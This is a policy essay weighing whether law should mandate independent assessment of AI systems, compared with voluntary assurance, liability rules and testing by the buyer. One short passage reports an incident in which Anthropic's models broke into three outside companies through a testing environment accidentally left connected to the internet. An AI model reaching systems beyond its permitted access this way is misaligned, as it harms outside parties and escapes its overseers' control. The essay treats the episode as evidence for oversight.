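Sanchez-Graells regards this as a structural conflict of interest. In *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* (2024), he points out that the unit using a system is usually the one that enforces the contract, and that it may accept lower accuracy to meet its own targets. The purchasing office is poorly placed to stop it. Orla Lynskey, reviewing his work in the law journal Jotwell, explains that the office normally acts on behalf of the department that wants the system, so policing that department would reverse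 their usual relationship.

Lynskey's example of the possible harm is Robodebt, an automated scheme through which the Australian government wrongly demanded that welfare recipients repay benefits. It is a good example of harm to people who are not party to a contract, but it is weaker support for testing vendors' products, because the government chose the method. Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and an assessor who checked only the software's arithmetic would have passed it. To protect claimants, an assessment has to cover how the buyer plans to use the system.

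Many agencies also lack the staff to do the work. *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol policy briefing by Sanchez-Graells, describes significant gaps in public buyers' digital skills and warns that relying on consultants to fill them adds to the risk. He uses accuracy to illustrate the skill required. No law could sensibly demand 90% accuracy from every AI system, because errors matter far more in some uses than in others. The buyer has to choose the figure, how and over what period to measure it, and how many faulty outputs in a row to tolerate, then revisit those choices as the system and its use change. A small agency negotiating all this with a large technology company will probably end up with the company's preferred terms.

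Vendors have the skills to assess their own systems, but they also have a reason to rate them favorably. Soder and Oueslati observe that whoever tests a general-purpose model has wide discretion over the method. A developer could therefore get a flattering result without falsifying anything, for example by choosing easier test cases or stopping once the results look good.

Supporters of a mandate often cite failures in other industries. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab's criticism of New York's law on frontier AI, cites the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, and 346 people died in two crashes. Schwab also cites the energy company Enron, which was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, consulting fees.

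Enron had an outside auditor, and the law already required the 737 MAX to be certified. Both cases show that a legal requirement can fail when the assessor depends on the company, so they are better arguments for strict rules on independence than for her broader conclusion that the law should require assessment.

### Who wants a mandate, and what they would require

Sanchez-Graells proposes moving the job of regulating AI from purchasing officers to an "AI in the Public Sector Authority" for the UK, independent of ministers and industry. Public bodies would need the authority's permission before deploying any AI system, whether they bought it or built it. The authority would also approve industry standards before buyers could rely on them in tenders, and write its own where none were good enough.

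Sanchez-Graells (2023) differs from most other proposals in not trusting private assessors. He rejects compulsory third-party certification because private bodies applying standards shaped by industry would be making decisions that belong to the public. He accepts that the public authority he proposes would face objections, but replies that most of them apply equally to purchasing officers, who are expected to do the same job now. This reply is convincing on expertise, because one authority could hire specialists that hundreds of agencies could not. It is less convincing on delay and error, because a single licensing body could hold up many useful projects and its mistakes would affect every agency at once.

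In March 2025, while the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, Soder and Oueslati argued that outside assessment before release should be the default. A developer would be exempt only if it searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. EU law already requires independent checks on products such as medical devices and machines, and the largest online platforms must undergo an outside audit every year. "If syringes and boilers are subject to third-party assessment," they ask, why not general-purpose AI models? The final code was less strict, with a second exemption and no obligation to sign.

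Some AI companies support a legal requirement that would cover them. In June, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published a framework for such a law. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would examine four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review stating where it disagreed with the developer.

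Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, because models are becoming dangerous too quickly. The company cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. The June framework therefore also includes options for the government to block a dangerous model, directly or through the courts.

Anthropic's later draft bill drew criticism for doing too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft, leaked in October, let evaluators certify their own qualifications and required the Commerce Department to win in court before blocking a model. The June framework had warned about companies shopping for lenient evaluators and suggested that governments might license evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's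 wording on overriding state laws.

Hashim compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 and still in committee that September. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. The second duty matters because, as Schwab points out, developers have a reason to promise little if they are audited only against their own promises. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

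Others asked for required audits when NTIA consulted on AI accountability. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US labor unions, argued that voluntary evaluations were insufficient. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group separate from the GovAI Coalition, wanted third parties to audit foundation model developers' models and governance, before and after release. NTIA favored requiring independent evaluations "where warranted" by risk. But not everyone who distrusted voluntary measures supported audits. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which warned that complex rules built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the leading companies and overburden small ones.

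### Which arguments support which mandate

A law could cover every purchase of AI, only purchases for high-risk uses, or only the most capable models. The lemons argument applies to every purchase, since a buyer can be as wrong about a cheap transcription tool as about a system for deciding benefits. But a $200,000 audit makes little sense for a product that does little damage when it fails. Protecting people outside the contract is a reason to cover high-risk uses, such as welfare, policing and medical care. It is also the strongest reason to make assessment compulsory, because better-informed buyers would still have interests that conflict with those people's.

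Mandates for the most capable models protect a different group, the general public, who might suffer from a cyberattack carried out with a model they never bought. Like voluntary pre-release testing, these mandates would do little for an agency choosing a benefits chatbot. The shared-cost argument favors testing a model once if thousands of products use it, but the tests would have to measure what buyers need to know, such as how often the model invents facts. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework requires that, but the bill would leave states free to write their own purchasing rules.

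The arguments about shared cost and self-grading both support requiring vendors to submit their products to an outside test. Robodebt shows why buyers need a duty as well. Sanchez-Graells would impose duties on both, with requirements for the technology and for how public bodies govern its use.

A law also has to settle what happens after a bad result. Publishing the result would be enough if the only problem were that buyers can't identify bad systems, since an informed buyer could go elsewhere. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, suggested an even lighter rule to NTIA, under which companies would disclose any third-party assurance or say they had none. Buyers would then at least know which companies lacked it. But disclosure would not help claimants if an agency read a poor report and bought the system anyway, and an agency without technical staff might not understand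 the report. Those two problems call for someone with the power to stop the purchase, and for a pass mark, which is hard to set while standards are immature.

Together, the arguments best support a mandate limited to high-risk uses, with an outside test of the product, a review of how the buyer plans to use it, and the power to refuse approval. The authority Sanchez-Graells proposes comes closest to this, although it would cover public bodies' AI in general.

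### Whether liability law already does the job

A vendor whose product causes harm can be sued for breach of contract or negligence. If the vendor expects to pay for the damage, it already has a reason to test carefully, and a mandate would add cost for little benefit.

Liability gives a vendor enough reason to test its system only if the vendor expects to pay for most of the harm. Suppose a faulty system would cause $10 million of harm, $2 million of testing would prevent it, and the vendor has a one in ten chance of having to pay for the harm. The testing is well worth doing, but the vendor's expected bill for the harm is only $1 million, so it saves money by skipping the tests.

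The chance of paying is probably often low. Sanchez-Graells argues that flaws in a risk assessment may become visible only after the harm is done, when reversing it may be impossible or too expensive. Some harms also spread so widely that nobody entitled to sue has enough reason to. He was writing about legal challenges to public purchasing decisions, but people seeking damages face the same obstacles. If software underpays 20,000 claimants by $150 each, the total loss is $3 million, but few would hire a lawyer over $150, and many would never learn that software was responsible. Class actions can help. Robodebt's victims obtained a settlement that way, but it came years after the scheme began, and the government paid it.

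The most capable models could cause more harm than their developers could pay for. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that in court, so a lawsuit over a $50 billion disaster would cost it no more than one over a $2 billion disaster.

The objection is stronger when a large buyer can spot errors quickly and has negotiated a contract that makes the vendor pay for them. A hospital network buying transcription software might need no further protection from the law. But few benefit claimants or small towns are in that position. A mandate also need not replace liability where it works. Anthropic's framework, for example, says that complying with a federal regime should not in itself give a developer immunity from state-law claims. A published assessment could make such claims easier to win by showing that the vendor knew about a fault before selling the system.

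## Two cases against a mandate: voluntary assessment and the danger of false assurance

Some opponents of a legal requirement value independent assessment but want customer demand to drive its growth. The British government has taken this approach, and many vendors prefer it because they fear the cost of compulsory testing and what it might expose. Others distrust the assessments themselves and worry that an official audit could make a harmful system look acceptable when governments should ban it, restrict its use, or let the people it harms sue.

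### Britain's plan to build the profession first

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) addresses a problem that any mandate would face, which is that customers can't yet tell a good assessor from a bad one. It neither proposes compulsory assessment nor argues directly against it, and it doesn't cover the certification of AI products. The government considered certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting whole firms. It judged the market too immature for the last two to achieve much. It preferred to start with individuals, but thought it might be too early to set up a regulated industry body even for them.

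Technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear which ones an assessor should have to meet. Certifying a procedure now could give the false impression that experts agree on it, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods as better ones appear. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took an average of six months to a year and many firms opted out because of the cost. A vendor could replace the model inside an AI product during that time.

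Some evidence also suggests that the assurance work on sale is poor. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but none came from an organization accredited by Britain's national accreditation service. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A law that took effect in these conditions would send vendors to assessors whose competence no accredited body had certified.

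The government plans to bring professional and standards bodies together in a consortium. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, help define the skills an assessor needs, and work out what information vendors should share. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. An £11 million fund is meant to pay for new methods of assessing the most capable systems.

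The market for AI assurance appears to be growing. The UK government counted 524 companies selling it in Britain, which employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The government estimates that this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. These totals are a poor guide to how many firms could examine a product for a buyer, because third-party assessors make up a relatively small part of them. They also don't show that the firms' customers ended up with better systems.

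The plan is least convincing on assessors' access to information. Assessors told the government that vendors often withhold what they need, and the plan proposes guidance on good practice, leaving stronger measures for later. Guidance may help vendors that are unsure what they can safely share, but it will do little when a vendor expects a bad result, because that vendor can decline the assessment.

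### Voluntary assessment in the United States

The White House has tried a voluntary approach with the largest AI developers. On September 29, 2026, their chief executives agreed to an accord that includes independent audits, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves."

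The accord does not define who may carry out the audits or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. A buyer comparing the two developers might learn only that both had met the commitment.

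The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes third-party assessment as a complement to a company's own tests, for use "where appropriate." That is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, but the developer decides what is appropriate, and it may have the most to lose from an outside test when a customer would most want one.

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a US nonprofit that promotes IVOs, proposes compulsory verification only for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself. It considers the stakes of these risks too high for participation to be optional. For ordinary harms to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system that rewards participation.

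In both tiers the government would license the IVOs and set the outcomes that a system must achieve. An outcome standard might allow a benefits chatbot to misstate a deadline in no more than one answer in 200. A standard for methods would require only that the assessor ask it 1,000 questions, without setting a limit on wrong answers. Fathom criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal law because it would standardize only the methods and let each developer hire its own auditor. IVOs would also have to test the system themselves, with their own tools, instead of checking that the company had followed its own policies.

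Most of what organizations buy would fall into the voluntary tier, because Fathom draws its line by the size of the possible harm. Tools that rank job applicants or check benefit claims can't cause a catastrophe, so claimants and others with no say in the purchase would have no guarantee of an assessment. Fathom supports a mandate for frontier models, but for buyers and the people they serve, its position amounts to opposing one.

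Demand for the voluntary tier is still weak. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, reports that industry wanted too little independent assurance and that investors were hesitant to fund it. Panelists mainly blamed a lack of visibility. Publicity would help if buyers don't know they can ask for an assessment, but not if a city is waiting for another city to pay for one.

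### What vendors object to

In August 2026, vendors' associations raised objections in their comments on the General Services Administration's draft contract clause for large language models. The draft did not require a third-party assessment, so their comments apply to a mandate only by analogy, but they are still useful evidence of what companies fear from outside scrutiny.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, is mainly concerned about cost. It describes a typical member as having fewer than ten developers, no in-house lawyer and no compliance staff. To show what such a company might have to spend, it quotes the Defense Department's estimates for the department's cybersecurity certification program. A small company would spend about $6,000 a year to assess itself at the lowest level, but more than $100,000 over three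 years for outside certification at the next level. The higher level also has stricter security requirements, so the outside assessment does not account for the whole difference.

A fixed cost like this favors large vendors. At about $35,000 a year, certification would take 7% of a company's federal sales if it sells $500,000 a year to the government, and less than 0.1% if it sells $50 million. The association predicts that small specialist firms would leave the market, and that the government would then pay higher prices for products less suited to its work. This is a good argument against requiring the same audit of every vendor, but a weaker one against a mandate that covers only high-risk uses or makes the developer of the underlying model pay for testing the parts that many products share.

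The association also pointed out that the rules could reduce outside testing. The draft defined an "LLM developer" partly by the tasks it performs, including testing. An independent security researcher whom a company hired to test an unreleased model might therefore have taken on a developer's contractual duties, such as keeping the model unbiased. The association asked for an exemption for people who test models that never handle government data.

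Many vendors also cannot give assessors access to the models they sell, because other companies built them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) adds that the model developers won't negotiate their standard terms or write a separate attestation for each customer. A requirement that applies only to the company signing the contract could penalize that company for a developer's refusal.

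The coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the federal government, was also concerned about trade secrets. It feared that requiring vendors to give the government enough technical detail to move its data elsewhere could reveal how they had designed their software. It complained about duplication, mostly in security incident reporting, where the draft added a 72-hour deadline to several existing ones. It asked GSA to accept certificates that vendors already hold, such as SOC 2 reports, which would save money, but only on security checks.

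A vendor's need for secrecy is a better reason to limit publication than to refuse assessment. A vendor that leaves a public FactSheet half empty because it fears competitors could show what it left out to an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement. The UK government mentions a pilot in which its AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined built secure enclaves, computing environments where one party can evaluate a model without the other handing it over. The coalition itself suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the large model companies and publish a list of accepted ones. Contractors would like that because it would save them work, and having a central body check each model once would save them more.

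### Market advantage, insurance and legal protection

If the law doesn't require vendors to submit to an assessment, they need another reason to do it, and the most obvious is more sales. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC now offer a package that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests and a retest every quarter. A vendor with this certificate could charge more or win contracts that its rivals lose.

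This works only if buyers can tell a demanding certificate from an easy one. Otherwise the market for certificates has the same problem as the used-car market. A lenient assessor can charge less, and its certificate looks much the same in a sales presentation, so vendors have little reason to pay for a harder test. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

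An insurer that pays for a vendor's mistakes has a financial reason to care how often the vendor makes them, and therefore whether its certificate is reliable. Suppose that an insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year in claims against an uncertified vendor and $300,000 against a certified one. It can cut the certified vendor's premium by up to $200,000, which would more than cover a certificate that costs $100,000. But if victims recover only a tenth of those amounts, the possible saving falls to $20,000, which is less than the certificate costs, and the vendor won't buy it. Insurance therefore can't make up for a legal system in which few victims claim compensation.

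Legal protection is the most valuable reward and the most disputed. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described Fathom's efforts to persuade state lawmakers to set up voluntary testing panels. Under the model, companies that proved they followed safety standards would get some immunity from claims over possible harms. This has a respectable purpose, which Fathom calls "legal clarity." A careful vendor can't know in advance what a court will regard as reasonable care, but with a certificate it would.

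A weak certificate could then protect the vendor of a bad product from liability. The vendor in the earlier liability example expected to pay only $1 million for a system that would do $10 million of harm. If it can buy a certificate for $100,000 from an assessor that misses the fault, and the certificate brings full immunity, it saves $900,000. The victims suffer the same harm and lose their chance of compensation. The vendor also has an incentive to look for the assessor most likely to miss the fault.

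Immunity would weaken the insurance incentive too, because an insurer that no longer expects claims has no need to inspect. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by replacing immunity with a presumption that a certified vendor took reasonable care, which the claimant could rebut. The presumption could cover only the version and the harms that the assessor tested, and a vendor that withheld information from the assessor would lose it. Because this protection is weaker than immunity, fewer vendors would volunteer for assessment.

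### How an audit can do harm

The critics who distrust audits would object to a mandate even if assessments were free and vendors kept no secrets. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu compared misleading audits to greenwashing, in which a company takes credit for environmental work it hasn't done. They argued that a badly designed audit can divert attention from the harms it was supposed to reduce, or even excuse them. People learn very little from the word "audited" unless they know who carried out the audit, what it covered and which standard it used.

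The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, went further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023). It argued that audits narrow the debate to technical faults that a company can measure and repair, such as unequal error rates, and leave out whether anyone should use the system at all. AI Now and others also warned NTIA that audits can strengthen the largest companies.

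An auditor could examine a product sold as a way to judge job applicants' honesty from their facial expressions, find that it gives men and women the same average score, and pass it on that basis. The finding would be accurate, but the audit would not have tested whether faces reveal honesty, and the employer could now say that an independent expert had approved its hiring process. A successful audit of facial recognition used to track protesters might even make matters worse, because correcting the errors would make the surveillance more effective.

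A weak audit can leave buyers worse off if they rely on it and stop checking for themselves, even for a product that nobody wants to ban. Suppose that a city's own trial catches 60 of every 100 bad systems, and that a certification audit catches 30. With the trial alone, the city buys 40 of the bad systems. If it drops the trial because the product has a certificate, it buys 70. If it keeps the trial and the audit catches 30% of the bad systems that the trial misses, it buys only 28. Small agencies without technical staff are the most likely to rely on the certificate alone.

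Buyers may naturally read too much into a favorable report. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong within it and writes a favorable report, which customers then read as an endorsement of the whole system. Rules on independence can add to this false assurance. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that one set of such rules for AI evaluators has loopholes that let captured evaluations look independent.

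The Center for Democracy & Technology, the advocacy group behind the rubric for scoring FactSheets, shares much of this concern but does not oppose assessment in general. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessors could overlook the main sources of risk and the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." The group cites New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

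Some of the difficulty is technical. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise a company lacks. But it is still hard to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know, or to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Requiring an assessment by law would not by itself solve these problems.

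### What the critics would do instead

AI Now would begin with rules that don't depend on an auditor. In August 2023, it joined the advocacy groups Accountable Tech and EPIC in publishing *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which asked governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, prohibit some uses of AI outright, and make companies prove that their other systems are not harmful. If the law banned public bodies from buying emotion recognition, for instance, a purchasing officer would only need to identify the product as emotion recognition. A vendor would also find it much harder to satisfy a clear prohibition with paperwork.

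Prohibitions can't settle most purchases, though. Nobody proposes to ban permit checkers or transcription software, and a city choosing among three such products still has to find out which one works. Requiring companies to prove that a system is harmless brings back the original difficulty, because somebody has to judge the proof. If the vendor writes it and no outsider examines it, the agency is relying on the vendor's unverified claims, as it would with a FactSheet.

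The two groups of opponents disagree most about lawsuits, the other alternative to a mandate. Fathom would offer legal protection as one of the main rewards for vendors that volunteer for assessment. Under full immunity, critics who rely on the courts to punish harmful systems would lose their best tool. Both groups agree that compliance costs can protect large companies from competition, so small vendors want lighter rules, while AI Now wants stricter limits on the large companies.

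The Center for Democracy & Technology's position is easier to combine with a mandate. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, the group's chief technologist, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The group also warns that the industry can capture assessors, and that companies' proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss civil rights violations. This implies that a public buyer should examine how a system treats the people it will affect, and decide beforehand what will happen if the system does badly.

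### How supporters of a mandate reply

Supporters of a mandate answer that if assessors aren't ready, governments can prepare them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently, because safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. A mandate would also create the steady demand that voluntary markets lack, and a firm is more likely to train assessors if it knows customers will have to hire them.

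This reply is persuasive about direction but not about timing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, observed that the blueprint's third-party audits and conditions on government purchasing depend on prerequisites it does not state. A law can deal with this by setting a later start date for mandatory assessment, which leaves time to set standards and license assessors. That date may slip, as the European Union's postponements show, but vendors and assessors would still know what to prepare for.

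Supporters also doubt that companies will reliably report their own failures. Fortune (2026) recounts how Anthropic, prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI, checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time, and it had no obligation to look or to tell anyone. The episode supports outside scrutiny of how developers run their tests, but it is weaker evidence for testing products before purchase, because a customer's trial of the finished model would probably not have revealed the break-ins.

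The best answer to the fear that audits will give buyers false assurance is that vendors already do so, with accuracy figures that no outsider has checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this case about the leading developers, whose claims outsiders cannot reliably judge and who face less rigorous scrutiny than companies that make consumer products or publish financial statements. But a poor audit can still be worse than a vendor's unchecked claim, because buyers may trust a certificate more than a salesperson.

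Supporters of a mandate can also accept some of AI Now's program. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most circumstances, and requires a conformity assessment for other high-risk uses. Drug regulation is another model. Tech Policy Press points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. The companies pay for those trials and largely run them, so the comparison doesn't show that a private third party has to do the testing. It better supports having a public body that sets the standard of proof and can refuse approval, which keeps drugs that fail their trials off the market.

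## The case for testing by the buyer

Some researchers would put the buyer in charge of testing, before the purchase and while the system is in use. Outside assessors would help design the tests and check the results. A public approval body can keep bad products off the market, but a buyer also needs to know whether a decent product will improve the buyer's own work. That depends on the buyer's cases, its staff and what it uses now.

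Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, make a legal argument for this view. They begin with a law school that nearly licensed a generative AI platform on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so the clause may have been boilerplate. A less careful buyer would have accepted it and lost the right to test the product.

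Many buyers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a fixed method of scoring. Ho and colleagues caution that passing the bar exam is a weak sign that a model can do legal work, that a model may have seen the questions during training, and that a benchmark can't distinguish between models once most of them score near the maximum. They also find it curious that technology companies run experiments on the color of a button, yet often deploy high-stakes AI based on demonstrations and success stories.

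Benchmarks and audits also lack a control group, so they can't show what difference a system makes. An accurate diagnostic tool won't reduce misdiagnosis if doctors ignore it. Ho and Martin helped run a randomized trial in Colorado of a generative AI tool that assists staff with fact-finding on benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results were better than historical figures, but staff who used it were no faster than the control group. A before-and-after comparison might have persuaded the state that the tool saved time. The trial also suggested the tool could make reviewers' decisions more consistent, which an agency might value more than speed.

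### What US law already provides

Ho and colleagues argue that federal agencies already have the authority, and often the duty, to evaluate the AI they buy. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure results against those goals. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of significant programs, and OMB guidance treats randomized trials as a gold standard for measuring a program's effect. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, requires written plans for testing major systems. It also lets agencies test a sample before placing a full order and requires contractors to keep evidence that their products meet the contract's quality requirements.

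Ho and colleagues propose that agencies evaluate AI projects more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Agencies would report performance measures for every project, add continuous quality checks where more is at stake, and save randomized trials for the most important systems.

The researchers acknowledge that agencies have rarely used these powers on AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The department also reported beating every target for a system that picks out suspicious travelers and cargo. Those targets included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not how often the system flagged innocent people. The Treasury has over 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff.

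A duty to evaluate therefore achieves little if the agency can choose measures it is sure to pass. Ho and colleagues accept this and describe the existing laws as scaffolding. They would add specific measures of error, independent access to data, and consequences for vendors that refuse to cooperate. They would also keep the evaluators independent of those who build and operate the system. An agency could borrow academic experts for a fixed period, or make the vendor hire a third party to monitor quality. Independent evaluators would partly address Sanchez-Graells's worry that a department will overlook faults in a system it wants, although the agency would still decide what to do about a bad result.

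### Why health researchers want tests at every site

Hospitals have debated local testing for longer than most other buyers of AI have. Developers of medical AI usually test a model on the kind of data they built it with, and thorough developers then test it on data from somewhere else, which researchers call external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argued that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, so passing external validation once falls well short of proving that a model works in general, though many treat it as proof.

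In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it, and keep repeating the test. They give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining, because patients, care and record-keeping differ between those places. Even identical predictions can have different effects, because staff in one hospital may act on a warning that staff in another ignore.

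Their two-page article makes an argument but doesn't compare the two methods, and "replaced" goes too far. *From bedside to bench* maintains that external validation is essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, but agrees that researchers must repeat it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the validation to how widely hospitals will use the model and how much harm it could do. A hospital choosing a product can use external results to reject any that failed at three similar hospitals, then run its own tests only on those that remain.

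Local validation has since entered professional guidance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI included it in their first recommendations on AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that covers how a hospital monitors and validates its AI. The certification does not apply to individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

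Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to large language models in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. They note that only 5% of 519 studies evaluating these models in health care used real patient data. A hospital that wants to know how a model would handle its own patients' records therefore has little published evidence to rely on.

### How a buyer can run the test

Suppose a county wants software to flag benefit applications with missing documents. It should write down the task and the errors it won't accept before a good sales presentation can influence the standard. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises buyers to check precision and recall as well as accuracy. Here, precision is the share of flagged applications that are incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete applications that the software flags.

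The county then collects 1,000 past applications and asks experienced caseworkers to recheck the original decisions, so that a product doesn't lose marks for disagreeing with a clerk's mistake. How many cases it needs depends partly on how rare the serious errors are. It keeps the cases away from vendors until the test, then runs every competing product on the same ones. If 100 of the applications are incomplete, the results for two products might look like this:

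| Result | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 90 | 150 |
| Incomplete applications caught | 81 | 96 |
| Incomplete applications missed | 19 | 4 |
| Precision | 90% | 64% |
| Recall | 81% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.2% |

Product B is probably the better choice, even though Product A is more accurate, if a missed document delays a family's benefits by a month and a false alarm takes a clerk two minutes to clear. B would spare 15 more families the delay, and its 45 extra false alarms would take an hour and a half of staff time. If the county had relied on the vendors' accuracy figures, it would have chosen A.

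Past cases can't show how the software will handle this month's applications. Youssef and colleagues recommend a "silent mode" as the next stage, in which the software processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. The county can compare the software's flags with its staff's findings and might learn, for instance, that the software can't read a new form. A pilot then shows whether the software helps. The county should randomly choose which applications staff handle with the software and which they handle as before, because without a control group it could make the mistake that the Colorado trial avoided.

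Paying in stages makes it easier to act on a bad result. On a $300,000 contract, the county might pay $30,000 for the pilot, a larger sum once the product passes an acceptance test, and the rest over the period of use. It could then abandon a failed product after spending a tenth of the price. Small vendors may struggle to wait for their money, so the pilot fee should at least cover their costs.

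The county should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or its settings, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. It needs new cases each time, because the vendor may have seen the old ones when they passed through its servers.

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that AI advances so fast that lengthy trials can become moot, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to a year-long pilot of a single model, but rapid change makes a private test set more valuable, since the county can run the next model on it in days. Ho and colleagues also argue that evaluation can speed up the adoption of tools that work, although they offer no measurements.

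### What the contract has to allow

The buyer needs the vendor's agreement to most of these steps, and should get it before signing. The Open Contracting Partnership and Ho and colleagues between them recommend many of the following terms:

- The buyer and any evaluators it hires may test the system and share the results with oversight bodies.
- The vendor provides a trial environment and charges separately for the pilot and for full use.
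- The vendor gives notice of changes, identifies each version, and restores the old version if the new one fails.
- The vendor hands over logs and its own error analyses on request.
- The vendor may not keep the buyer's test cases or train on them.
- Later payments depend on test results, and the buyer may leave if the system fails.

Government contracts rarely go into this much detail. In thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate and only 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state that doesn't secure the right to test a system can go without it for years.

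Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress and OMB make "no testing" clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. This would cost vendors much less than a compulsory audit and would help agencies that lack the leverage to negotiate. They also want OMB to clarify a rule in M-25-22 that protects an agency's right to disclose test results "internally" but doesn't make clear whether that includes outside evaluators working for the agency.

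### Buyers that can't do it alone

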